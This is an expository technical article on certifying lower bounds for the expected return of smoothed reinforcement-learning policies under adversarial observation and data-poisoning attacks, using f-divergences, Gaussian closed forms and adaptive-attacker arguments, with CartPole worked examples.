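# Certifying the return of an attacked policy with f-divergences and convex optimisation

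## What does a certified return promise, and what is an f-divergence?

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Many agents choose their actions with a neural network, and a small, well-chosen change to the network's input can change its output completely. Someone who can tamper with a robot's sensor readings may therefore be able to make the robot fail. Certification is the attempt to prove a lower bound on the agent's average total reward under any attack of a stated strength. One way to obtain this bound combines random noise in the observations, a family of distances between probability distributions called f-divergences, and a small convex optimisation problem.

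### The agent and the attacker

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, based only on the current state and action. The policy is the agent's rule for turning an observation into an action, or into a probability distribution over actions. An episode is one run of the task, and the return, J, is the total reward in an episode. Some definitions of the return discount later rewards, which means giving them less weight.

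The running example is CartPole, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole standing on it from falling. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses a version in which the agent observes four numbers describing the motion of the cart and pole. Each step with the pole upright earns a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Once the pole leans past a set angle, all further rewards are zero. The return is therefore the number of steps before the pole falls, between 0 and 200.

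Now let an attacker alter the readings. At step t the true state is $s_t$, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$, and the agent acts on $s_t+\delta_t$. The pole does not move because of this. As Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, set out the problem, the next state and the reward still depend on the true state and on the action the agent took. All the harm comes through badly chosen pushes. The attacker wants the lowest expected return that a budget B allows:

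$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t),\qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\ \le B .$$

The attacker can choose each perturbation $\delta_t$ based on everything that has happened so far in the episode, which complicates the proofs considerably.

The square root in the constraint is the ℓ2 norm of the whole sequence of perturbations. Other norms describe other attackers, such as the ℓ1 norm, which adds up absolute sizes, and the ℓ0 norm, which counts changes. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) uses the ℓ0 norm for an attacker who replaces some of the agent's actions but does not change the readings.

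An episode budget and a per-step budget allow different attacks. With an episode budget of B = 1 in the ℓ2 norm, an attacker can put the whole perturbation into one reading or spread it evenly over 200 readings at about 0.07 each. An attacker limited to 0.1 per step cannot change any single reading as much, but over 200 steps the perturbations can reach a total ℓ2 norm of about 1.41, which a certificate for an episode budget of 1 does not cover. Mu and colleagues plot their ℓ2 certificates for CartPole at episode budgets up to 1, so a reader who mistakes those budgets for per-step limits will greatly overestimate the protection.

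Agents with a memory raise a similar subtlety. Kumar and colleagues also trained a CartPole agent that takes the last five observations as input, and they let the attacker alter each observation only once, when it first arrives. The altered observation stays in the agent's memory and affects its choices for several steps, but the change counts only once toward the attacker's limit.

### What a certificate adds to testing

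A successful attack on an agent shows that its worst-case return is at least that bad, but no number of failed attacks shows that it is no worse. Mu and colleagues want proofs for this reason. Researchers have proposed many empirical defences for reinforcement learning, and stronger attacks have later defeated policies that had looked robust. A certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case return that holds for every attacker within the budget, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet.

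The true worst case lies between the certified lower bound and the return measured under attack, and the gap can be hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agent in a one-round version of the video game Pong and found it much more robust than the certificate guaranteed. They could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Even a loose bound can be useful, though. In several settings, an undefended agent's measured performance under a practical attack fell below the level they could prove for the smoothed agent under any attack.

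No certificate of this kind covers an attacker who exceeds the budget or tampers with something other than the observations. The certified return is estimated from sampled episodes, because nobody can compute an expected return exactly for a task of realistic size. It therefore holds only with a stated confidence, which was 99% in Mu and colleagues' experiments.

### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

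Some certificates cover a single action by giving a radius around an observation within which no perturbation changes the agent's choice. In CartPole, if the attacker cannot change any push during the episode, the return cannot change either, so the guarantee is strong where it holds. But a wrong push may not lower the return if the next push corrects it. A radius at one state also does not measure how much return is lost once the attacker exceeds it and the agent drifts to states it would not otherwise have visited.

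Other certificates bound the probability that the return exceeds a threshold. Kumar and colleagues' main theorem, for example, uses this probability without an attack to give a lower bound on it under attack. They then combine the bounds for many thresholds into a bound on the average return.

Strictly, a certified return is a lower bound on the expected return, $\mathbb{E}[J]$, so it gives only a weak guarantee about individual episodes. If a CartPole agent has a certified return of 135, at least 35% of its episodes must last 100 steps or more, since no episode can earn more than 200. No stronger conclusion follows, because the agent could score 200 about 35% of the time and just under 100 otherwise. Conversely, a guarantee that 90% of episodes last at least 150 steps implies an expected return of at least 135, because returns in CartPole are never negative.

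When occasional disasters matter more than the average, the expected return may be the wrong quantity to certify. Li and colleagues instead certify an exponential utility of the return $J$, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta J}]$ with $\beta < 0$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this is roughly the mean return minus a penalty proportional to the variance, so an erratic agent scores worse than a steady one with the same mean.

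### The certificate covers the noisy policy

These return certificates need a policy that acts on randomised inputs. Given a trained policy π, the smoothed policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before acting:

$$\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)=\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The change adds one random draw per step and requires no knowledge of the network inside π. Even if the network always gives the same action for the same input, the smoothed policy has a probability distribution over actions, and a slightly altered reading shifts that distribution slightly. Near the point where the original network would switch from left to right, the smoothed policy moves gradually from mostly left to mostly right, and this gradual change makes a proof possible.

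The proof then applies only to the smoothed policy, so it gives no guarantee if the original network is deployed instead. Deploying the original can still be tempting, because noise lowers performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports certified action radii for agents that must find routes without colliding. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut their success rate without any attack to about 65%, so the researchers deployed the unsmoothed model and used the certificate to check how smooth the model had become through training. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the certificate as a guarantee for the deployed model. Kumar and colleagues reduce the performance loss by also adding the noise during training, so that the agent learns to cope with it.

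When the policy is random, an attack changes the probability distribution over episodes. The clean distribution, p, governs an episode's states, noisy observations and actions when nobody interferes, and the attacked distribution, q, governs them under attack. Li and colleagues write each distribution as a product over steps, with three factors per step: the transition probability, the density of the noisy observation, and the policy's probability for the action. An attack on the readings changes only the density of the noisy observation, by moving its centre from $s_t$ to $s_t+\delta_t$.

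### Measuring the shift

An f-divergence is a measure of how far q lies from p. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average it over the likelihood ratio q/p:

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)\right]=\sum_x p(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right),$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. It can never be negative: the ratio averages exactly 1 under p, and the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-divergence Inequalities*, trace the idea to work by Ali and Silvey and by Csiszár, who generalised the older relative entropy, now usually called KL divergence.

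Suppose that at some moment the smoothed CartPole policy pushes left with probability 0.9, and that an altered reading lowers this to 0.7. Each choice is like a coin flip in which heads means pushing left. The clean coin p lands heads 90% of the time, and the attacked coin q lands heads 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio q/p is 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for heads and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for tails.

For total variation, f(u) is half the distance from u to 1, and the two outcomes contribute

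$$0.9\times\tfrac12\times 0.222\;+\;0.1\times\tfrac12\times 2\;=\;0.1+0.1\;=\;0.2 .$$

Total variation has a direct reading: no event changes its probability by more than 0.2. For KL divergence, with f(u) = u log u and natural logarithms, the sum simplifies to

$$0.7\,\log\frac{0.7}{0.9}\;+\;0.3\,\log\frac{0.3}{0.1}\;\approx\;-0.176+0.330\;=\;0.154 .$$

This number, 0.154, is the average evidence, in units of log-likelihood, that each flip of the attacked coin gives an observer trying to tell which of the two coins it is. After 20 flips the total averages about 3.1, which corresponds to odds of roughly 22 to 1 in favour of the attacked coin. KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. Swapping the coins changes it to 0.116, while total variation stays at 0.2.

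The table lists the functions f in the form given in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) and adds the values for the coins.

| Divergence | f(u) | Value for the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | 0.2 |
| KL | $u\log u$ | 0.154 |
| Chi-square | $(u-1)^2$ | 0.444 |
| Hockey-stick, factor γ ≥ 1 | $\max(u-\gamma,\,0)$ | 0.1 for γ = 2 |

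Hockey-stick divergence is named after the graph of f, which is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line. It equals the largest amount by which q's probability of an event exceeds γ times p's. For these coins with γ = 2, that event is tails and the divergence is 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. At γ = 1 the divergence equals total variation. For these coins it is zero when γ is 3 or more, because no outcome is more than three times as likely under q as under p.

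Rényi divergence is not itself an f-divergence, but each member of the family is an increasing function of one. For an order α other than 1, take $f(u)=(u^\alpha-1)/(\alpha-1)$, call the result $H_\alpha$, and set

$$R_\alpha(q\,\|\,p)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\big(1+(\alpha-1)H_\alpha(q\,\|\,p)\big).$$

At order 2, $H_2$ is the chi-square divergence, so the coins have a Rényi divergence of log 1.444 ≈ 0.368. As α approaches 1, the formula tends to KL divergence. The logarithm is convenient over many steps because it makes the divergences of independent steps add. Ten independent flips therefore have a Rényi divergence of 3.68, while their chi-square divergence is 38.5.

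The definition also explains why the noise is necessary. If a policy without noise always pushes left and the attack makes it always push right, the two distributions do not overlap, so total variation is 1, its maximum, and KL divergence is infinite, however small the change in the reading was.

### From a perturbation to a return

Limiting the perturbation also limits the divergence between q and p, because the noise around the true reading largely overlaps with the noise around the altered one. Every attacked distribution within the budget therefore lies in a divergence ball around p, the set of all distributions whose divergence from p is at most some radius ρ. A convex program can find the lowest expected return over that ball, which is a certified return.

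A crude bound for CartPole can be calculated without the convex program. Suppose the total variation between clean and attacked episodes is at most 0.2. Returns span a range of 200, so the expected return can fall by at most 0.2 × 200 = 40, and an agent that averages 190 steps without an attack has a certified return of 150. The convex program improves on this bound by using the whole distribution of returns instead of only their range. With either method, the ball will usually contain distributions that no attacker could produce. These can only lower the minimum, so the certified return may be lower than the true worst case, but it remains valid.

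Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) introduced the approach in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* to prove that a classifier's predicted label will not change. They wanted a method that works with arbitrary smoothing noise and requires only the ability to run the model. Mu and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as ReCePS, which certifies the return of a whole episode instead of a label. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang and colleagues (2020) call the optimisation straightforward but say the step before it is difficult, because someone has to work out by hand, for each kind of noise and each divergence, how large a ball must be to contain every shift the attacker can make.

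## How does a limit on the perturbation become a limit on the action distribution?

At each decision of a smoothed policy, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of ℓ2 length at most $B$ to the true reading $s$, and the policy then adds Gaussian noise. The network receives the result, $o$, and outputs an action $a$. With or without the attack, $o$ follows a Gaussian distribution of known width, so the divergence between the two cases can be calculated without examining the network. The divergence between the two resulting action distributions can be no larger, because f-divergences satisfy the data-processing inequality.

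The argument assumes that the attacker chooses $\delta$ before the policy draws its noise. An attacker who saw the noise first could perturb the observation only when the noise was already harmful. The distribution of the attacked observation would then no longer be a shifted copy of the clean distribution.

### The network cannot enlarge the shift

Let $p(o)$ and $q(o)$ be the clean and attacked densities of the noisy observation, and let $\pi(a\mid o)$ be the probability of action $a$ when the network's input is $o$. The action probabilities are averages over the observations:

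$$p(a)=\int p(o)\,\pi(a\mid o)\,do,\qquad q(a)=\int q(o)\,\pi(a\mid o)\,do .$$

The data-processing inequality is the statement that, for every f-divergence,

$$D_f\big(q_{\text{action}}\,\|\,p_{\text{action}}\big)\ \le\ D_f\big(q_{\text{obs}}\,\|\,p_{\text{obs}}\big).$$

The proof is short. Fix an action $a$ and collect all the clean observations that lead to it. The average of $q(o)/p(o)$ over those observations is exactly $q(a)/p(a)$. Since $f$ is convex, $f$ of an average is never more than the average of $f$, which gives

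$$f\!\left(\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\right)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}\right)\Big|\,a\right].$$

Averaging both sides over the actions, with weights $p(a)$, turns the left side into the divergence between the action distributions and the right side into the divergence between the observation distributions.

The proof does not depend on what the network computes, so the same bound covers a linear rule and a very large network, and a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action as well as one that picks at random. The bound must therefore hold for the worst possible network, which makes it looser than necessary for most networks.

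An attack can change the action distribution less than it changes the noisy observations. In a toy version of CartPole with a single reading, an agent pushes left whenever the noisy reading falls below a threshold, which happens 90% of the time without an attack. Raising the reading by half a noise standard deviation, $B=0.5\sigma$, lowers this to 78%, so the total variation between the action distributions is 0.117. Between the noisy observations, it is 0.197. The two total variations are equal only if the threshold lies exactly halfway between the true and the altered reading, in which case the probability of pushing left falls from 60% to 40%. Even then, the KL divergence is 0.079 for the actions and 0.125 for the observations, because turning a continuous reading into one of two pushes discards information.

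### Closed forms for Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise, every f-divergence between the clean and attacked observations depends only on the ratio $r=B/\sigma$. Rose and Oprea derive this from the data-processing inequality, which holds with equality when the processing step is reversible. Rotating the axes is reversible, so it leaves the divergence unchanged, and we can rotate them until the whole perturbation lies along one axis. The other coordinates then carry the same noise with or without the attack, so they don't affect the divergence. A perturbation of a given ℓ2 length therefore produces the same divergence in a reading of four numbers as in an image of several thousand pixels. The divergences also grow with $r$, so an attacker who wants the largest shift uses the full budget, whichever $f$ the defender chooses.

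All the formulas come from the log-likelihood ratio $\log(q(o)/p(o))$, which is normally distributed with variance $r^2$ and has mean $-r^2/2$ under $p$ and $+r^2/2$ under $q$. The KL divergence is the mean under $q$, $r^2/2$. The average under $p$ of the likelihood ratio raised to the power $\alpha$ is $\exp(\alpha(\alpha-1)r^2/2)$, from which the Rényi divergence follows. Subtracting 1 from this average at $\alpha=2$ gives the chi-square divergence. The hockey-stick divergence with factor $\gamma$ is the probability under $q$ that the likelihood ratio exceeds $\gamma$, minus $\gamma$ times the probability of the same event under $p$. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives total variation. Below, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

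| Divergence | Closed form | $B=0.5\sigma$ | $B=\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $2\Phi\!\left(\frac{B}{2\sigma}\right)-1$ | 0.197 | 0.383 |
| KL | $\frac{B^2}{2\sigma^2}$ | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Chi-square | $\exp\!\left(\frac{B^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1$ | 0.284 | 1.718 |
| Rényi, order α | $\frac{\alpha B^2}{2\sigma^2}$ | 0.25 for α = 2 | 1 for α = 2 |
| Hockey-stick, factor γ ≥ 1 | $\Phi\!\left(\frac{B}{2\sigma}-\frac{\sigma\log\gamma}{B}\right)-\gamma\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{B}{2\sigma}-\frac{\sigma\log\gamma}{B}\right)$ | 0.026 for γ = 2 | 0.191 for γ = 2 |

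The divergences grow at very different rates with the perturbation. Doubling it from $0.5\sigma$ to $\sigma$ roughly doubles total variation, quadruples KL divergence and multiplies chi-square divergence by about six. With an attack budget of $B=1$ and noise of $\sigma=0.2$, so that $B=5\sigma$, total variation is 0.988 and chi-square divergence is about 70 billion.

For a given attacker, only adding more noise shrinks these numbers. Keeping the total variation of one decision below 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation about four times the size of the perturbation.

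The formulas also give a lower bound on the perturbation needed to produce a given change in behaviour. In the earlier example, the policy's probability of pushing left falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The total variation between those action distributions is 0.2, which requires a perturbation of at least $0.51\sigma$. The KL divergence gives a lower bound of $0.55\sigma$, and the chi-square divergence gives $0.61\sigma$. All three bounds hold, so the largest, from chi-square, is the most useful here. For a fall from 0.6 to 0.4, total variation gives the largest bound, again $0.51\sigma$, while KL and chi-square give only about $0.40\sigma$ and $0.39\sigma$.

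The best divergence depends on the policy, and a defender can impose several bounds at once. *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) studies this dependence for classifiers, and how the choice of noise determines which attackers the guarantee covers.

### Matching the noise to the attacker's norm

Gaussian noise suits a defence against perturbations with limited ℓ2 norm. If the attacker has a different kind of limit, the defender has to find the largest ℓ2 norm the perturbation can have, or use a different kind of noise.

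An ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each number separately, can become a much larger ℓ2 limit when converted. If the attacker can change each of an image's $d$ pixels by at most $c$, the ℓ2 length of the change can reach $c\sqrt d$. The factor $\sqrt d$ is only 2 for CartPole's four readings, but it is 84 for a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, a common input for agents that play Atari games.

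If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each by one grey level (1/255), the perturbation's ℓ2 length can reach 0.33. With $\sigma=0.05$, this length is $6.6\sigma$ and the total variation is 0.999, so the bound is useless against a change that nobody could see. Bringing the ratio of length to $\sigma$ back to 0.5 would require noise with $\sigma\approx0.66$, which would obscure the image.

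Noises other than Gaussian can give useful bounds against an ℓ1 limit. Laplace noise of scale $b$ has a density proportional to $\exp(-\|z\|_1/b)$, so moving its centre by an ℓ1 distance $B$ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{B/b}$. Gaussian noise has no such cap, because its likelihood ratio grows without limit far from the centre. With uniform noise on the interval from $-w$ to $w$, an ℓ1 attacker can reach a total variation of at most $B/2w$, provided that $B\le 2w$. However, the KL and chi-square divergences are infinite for any nonzero shift, because some attacked observations could never have occurred without the attack.

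The next table applies Rose and Oprea's formulas to an ℓ1 attacker with $B=0.5\sigma$. All three noises have the same standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and for each, the worst-case attack puts the whole budget on one coordinate.

| Noise | Total variation | KL | Hockey-stick, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.026 |
| Laplace | 0.298 | 0.200 | 0.007 |
| Uniform | 0.144 | infinite | 0.144 |

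Uniform noise is best by total variation and worst by the other two measures. Laplace noise is worst by total variation, but no likelihood ratio can exceed 2.03 at this budget, which almost rules out events that become more than twice as likely. Its KL divergence grows roughly linearly with the size of the perturbation when the perturbation is large, while the Gaussian's grows with the square, so Laplace noise has the lower KL divergence for perturbations above about $1.8\sigma$.

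In Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the attacker altered training images. Uniform noise was competitive only against ℓ1 attackers who had altered less than about 1.2% of the images. Laplace noise was competitive only against ℓ1 attackers who had altered more than that, and even then it was only marginally better than Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise is therefore a sensible default, and matching the noise to an ℓ1 limit may help little.

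Gaussian noise is poorly suited to an attacker who can completely overwrite a few entries. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, overwriting $k$ of them can produce a perturbation with ℓ2 length $\sqrt k$, and masking it would take far more noise than the policy can tolerate. Replacing entries at random suits this attack better, because the divergence between the noised original and the noised attacked observation then depends only on how many entries the attacker changed.

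### The ℓ1 formula in ReCePS

The preprint *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) offers a certificate for ℓ1 attacks that uses Gaussian noise and total variation. For a budget $B$, its theorem gives the total variation as $2\Phi\big(\frac{B}{2\sigma^2}-1\big)$. This is a misprint of the standard formula, $2\Phi\big(\frac{B}{2\sigma}\big)-1$, in which the 1 is outside the function and σ is not squared. The version published in 2024 repeats the misprint.

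The printed formula cannot be right. With no perturbation the two distributions are identical, so their total variation is zero, but the formula gives 0.317. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $B=0.1$ it gives 1.197, although total variation cannot exceed 1, and the correct value is 0.197.

For σ below 1, the mistaken printed value is always larger than the true one, so a certificate based on it would be valid but weaker than necessary. It would guarantee nothing for budgets of $2\sigma^2$ or more, a threshold of 0.08 when $\sigma=0.2$. Mu and colleagues plot ℓ1 results for CartPole at budgets up to 0.5 and report that more noise makes the policy more robust, so they probably used a different formula in the experiments.

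With the correct formula, the ℓ1 certificate is the same as the ℓ2 certificate. The ℓ2 norm of a vector never exceeds its ℓ1 norm, so a perturbation with ℓ1 norm at most $B$ also has ℓ2 norm at most $B$. Any earlier method that certifies against ℓ2 attacks with Gaussian noise therefore also covers ℓ1 attacks of the same size. For a single decision, Gaussian noise gives no smaller divergence bound against the ℓ1 attacker, because an attacker who alters only one number can reach both limits at once. A certificate that took advantage of the ℓ1 limit would need a different noise distribution, such as Laplace or uniform.

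### Policies that are already random

Some policies are random without any added observation noise. In a Gaussian policy, common for continuous controls such as steering or torque, the network outputs a mean $m(s)$ and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution with that mean. In a softmax policy, the network outputs a score for each action, and the agent picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Altering the observation changes the mean or the scores, and a limit on that change bounds the divergence between the original and altered action distributions.

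Network verification provides the limit by computing a range guaranteed to contain the network's output for every input the attacker could produce. The simplest method passes intervals through the network layer by layer. If each input to a unit can change by at most $c$, the unit's weighted sum can change by at most $c$ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and an increasing activation function maps the ends of one interval to the ends of the next. Exact methods find the true range but are slow on large networks. Faster methods return a wider range, which gives a weaker but still valid bound.

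The calculation is easiest when the standard deviation of the action, $\sigma_a$, is fixed. The clean and attacked action distributions are then two Gaussians of equal width, and the formulas in the first table apply with the movement of the mean in place of $B$ and $\sigma_a$ in place of σ:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|m(s+\delta)-m(s)\|_2^2}{2\sigma_a^2},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|m(s+\delta)-m(s)\|_2}{2\sigma_a}\right)-1 .$$

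Suppose a robot's network outputs a mean torque of 0.30 at the true reading, and the standard deviation $\sigma_a$ is 0.2. Verification shows that the mean stays between 0.24 and 0.38 for every reading the attacker could produce. The mean can therefore move by at most 0.08, or $0.4\sigma_a$, which gives a KL divergence of at most 0.08 and a total variation of at most 0.159.

If the true reading could be anywhere in that region, the defender must allow for the full width of the range, 0.14, which raises the bounds to 0.245 and 0.274.

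Many networks output the standard deviation as well as the mean, and the attacker can then change both. For a single control with clean values $m_0,\sigma_0$ and attacked values $m_1,\sigma_1$, the KL divergence is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(m_1-m_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12 .$$

For a fixed shift in the mean, this divergence is largest at one end of the verified range of $\sigma_1$, so checking both ends is enough. If the robot's standard deviation could lie between 0.18 and 0.24, the bound would rise from 0.08 to 0.118. Chi-square divergence is more sensitive to an increase in variance, and becomes infinite once the attacked variance reaches twice the clean variance.

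For a softmax policy, suppose we have verified that no score can move by more than $u$. The odds of any set of actions then change by a factor of at most $e^{2u}$, and the total variation distance between the original and perturbed action distributions is at most $\tanh(u/2)$. With $u=0.3$, the bound on total variation is 0.149, and a policy that pushes left with probability 0.9 would still do so with probability at least 0.83. Verifying the differences between scores can give a tighter bound than verifying each score separately, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the policy unchanged.

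Unlike smoothing, this approach doesn't feed the network noisy inputs, and it bounds the divergence without sampling. But it requires access to the network's weights, and it works well only if small changes in the reading cause small changes in the network's output. If a small change in the reading could move the robot's mean torque by 1.0, the total variation bound would be 0.988 and the certificate would be useless. As with smoothing, the guarantee covers only the random policy, so it no longer applies if engineers switch a Gaussian policy to its mean action after training, as they often do.

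### When the attacker alters the training data

The same reasoning covers an attacker who poisons the data an agent learns from, if the training itself is random. The dataset replaces the observation, and the learned policy replaces the action. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that learn only from recorded episodes. It adds noise to the training updates so that the learned policy satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, where δ is a small probability, not a perturbation. For any two datasets that differ in at most a stated number of records, and any set $S$ of possible policies, this requires $q(S)\le e^{\varepsilon}p(S)+\delta$. Subtracting $e^{\varepsilon}p(S)$ from both sides and taking the worst $S$ shows that the hockey-stick divergence with factor $\gamma=e^{\varepsilon}$ is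 at most δ. The condition also holds with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, so for returns between 0 and $b$ the expected return after poisoning is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(\mathbb{E}[J]-b\delta)$, where $\mathbb{E}[J]$ is the expected return after clean training. An agent with a clean average of 190 out of 200, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01 would have a certified return of about 154. This is an average over the randomness of training, so it does not guarantee the return of one particular trained network. On the Atari game Freeway, Liu and colleagues certified a loss of less than half the return with 7.17% of the recorded episodes poisoned, about 70 of 976. They give 0.008% for *COPA* (2022), an earlier defence, but *COPA* certifies particular episodes in a deterministic game, cut to 400 of their usual 2,000 steps. In a fairer comparison, of single actions at a similar average return, the chosen action withstood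 the poisoning of 58.7 episodes on average, against 10.1 for *COPA*. The noise lowered the agent's average return from 20.1 to 16.6.

Rose and Oprea randomise the training data and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Their framework covers classifiers, not returns. They train many models, each on a random draw of $k$ examples with noise added, so that most draws contain few poisoned examples. Since f-divergences are convex in the pair of distributions, the overall divergence is at most the average of the divergences for draws with 0, 1, 2 or more poisoned examples. For draws of 100 with 1% of the data poisoned, random selection alone gives a total variation of 0.63. If the attacker can move each poisoned image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 lowers this to 0.48. The method takes a lot of computation, since they trained 10,000 models for MNIST. *CRFL* (2021)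 instead adds noise to the parameters of a classifier that many participants train jointly, and uses the closed form for KL divergence to certify the classifier's predictions against poisoned contributions.

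## Does the bound survive an attacker who adapts during the episode?

With Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 budget $B$ for the whole episode, the bound is no weaker when the attacker chooses each perturbation after seeing how the agent reacted to the earlier ones. The closed forms for Gaussian noise cover a single noisy reading, while a CartPole episode has up to 200. They still apply because every f-divergence between clean and attacked episodes is at most what one perturbation of length $B$ would produce in a single reading. Other kinds of noise, and attacks on actions, require separate arguments.

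### The second perturbation can depend on the first noise draw

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using a two-step episode in which the true readings never vary. At the first step, the clean and attacked noisy readings follow two Gaussians of equal width, as they do for a single decision. The agent's action then reveals something about the noise it drew, which the attacker can use to choose the second perturbation.

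Suppose the attacker leaves the first reading alone. If noise pushes that reading above its true value, the attacker raises the second reading by $B$, and otherwise lowers it by $B$. A plot of the two noisy readings would show a round Gaussian cut in half, with one half moved up and the other down. Shifting the clean distribution can't produce this shape. The average perturbation is zero, although the attacker uses the full budget every time. The standard ℓ2 certificate for smoothed classifiers doesn't apply here because it compares two round Gaussians.

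Kumar and colleagues allow an attacker who sees the true states, the past actions and all the past noisy readings, and who may also randomise their choices. Both the environment and the agent may have memory, so the proof also covers the CartPole agent that acts on its last five observations.

### KL divergence adds up over the episode

Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened before the agent draws its noise at step $t$, including the results of any coins the attacker has tossed. Since the attack changes only the densities of the noisy observations, the factors for the transitions and the policy's choices cancel in the likelihood ratio:

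$$\frac{q(\text{episode})}{p(\text{episode})}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{q(o_t\mid h_t)}{p(o_t\mid h_t)} .$$

Once we fix the history, $\delta_t$ is a fixed vector, and the two densities at step $t$ are Gaussians a distance $\|\delta_t\|_2$ apart. Taking the logarithm and averaging under $q$ gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\|\delta_t\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]\ \le\ \frac{B^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

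This is the closed form for a single reading, and the number of steps does not appear in it. The bound would hold even if the attacker kept the sum of squared perturbations within $B^2$ only on average over attacked episodes.

The cancellation requires that the attack leave the transitions unchanged. Mu and colleagues define the attacked episode so that the perturbed state enters the transition rule, which, taken literally, would let the attacker move the pole. The argument works for the attack described in their statement of the attacker's goal, which changes only the policy's input.

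Summing total variation over the steps gives a much looser bound than summing KL divergence. Suppose an attacker with $B=\sigma$ spreads the budget evenly over 100 steps, so that each perturbation has length $0.1\sigma$. The total variation at each step is 0.0399, and the sum is 3.99, which is useless as a bound because total variation never exceeds 1. Multiplying the chances that the clean and attacked readings agree at each step, then subtracting the product from 1, gives a slightly better bound of 0.983. The true limit on total variation over the whole episode is 0.383. The sum is so loose because total variation is roughly proportional to the size of a small perturbation, whereas KL divergence is proportional to its square. Cutting the budget into 100 equal parts therefore multiplies the summed total variation by about 10 but leaves the summed KL divergence at 0.5.

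Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence. In this example the limit is 0.5, which is valid but still well above 0.383.

A Rényi divergence bound also holds against an adaptive attacker. At step $t$, the average under $p$ of the likelihood ratio to the power $\alpha$ is $\exp(\alpha(\alpha-1)\|\delta_t\|_2^2/2\sigma^2)$, whatever the history. Working backwards from the last step shows that, for $\alpha>1$, an attacker with squared budget $b^2$ left can multiply the episode's average by at most $\exp(\alpha(\alpha-1)b^2/2\sigma^2)$, however they divide the budget. The Rényi divergence of the whole episode is therefore at most $\alpha B^2/2\sigma^2$, and setting $\alpha=2$ gives the same chi-square formula as for one reading. Unlike the KL bound, this one needs the budget to hold in every episode. An attacker who kept to it only on average could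 save the whole budget for a rare, very large perturbation, which would make the chi-square divergence enormous.

Privacy researchers have studied another form of this problem, in which an analyst sends a database a series of questions, receives noisy answers, and chooses each question and its privacy loss after seeing the earlier answers. A privacy filter is a rule that stops the questions before the total privacy loss exceeds a fixed limit. In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic (2020) showed that Rényi privacy losses still add under such a rule. The analyst's choice of question corresponds to the attacker's choice of perturbation, and the limit corresponds to the episode budget.

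### The adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma

Kumar and colleagues prove the exact limit for events. If an event, such as a return of at least 100, has probability at least $p$ without an attack, then under any attack within the budget it has probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

The proof starts from the classical Neyman-Pearson lemma. For two known distributions, the event that loses the most probability consists of the outcomes with the lowest likelihood ratios $q/p$. For an adaptive attacker this set can have a very complicated shape, so the proof replaces the attacker, step by step, with a simpler one.

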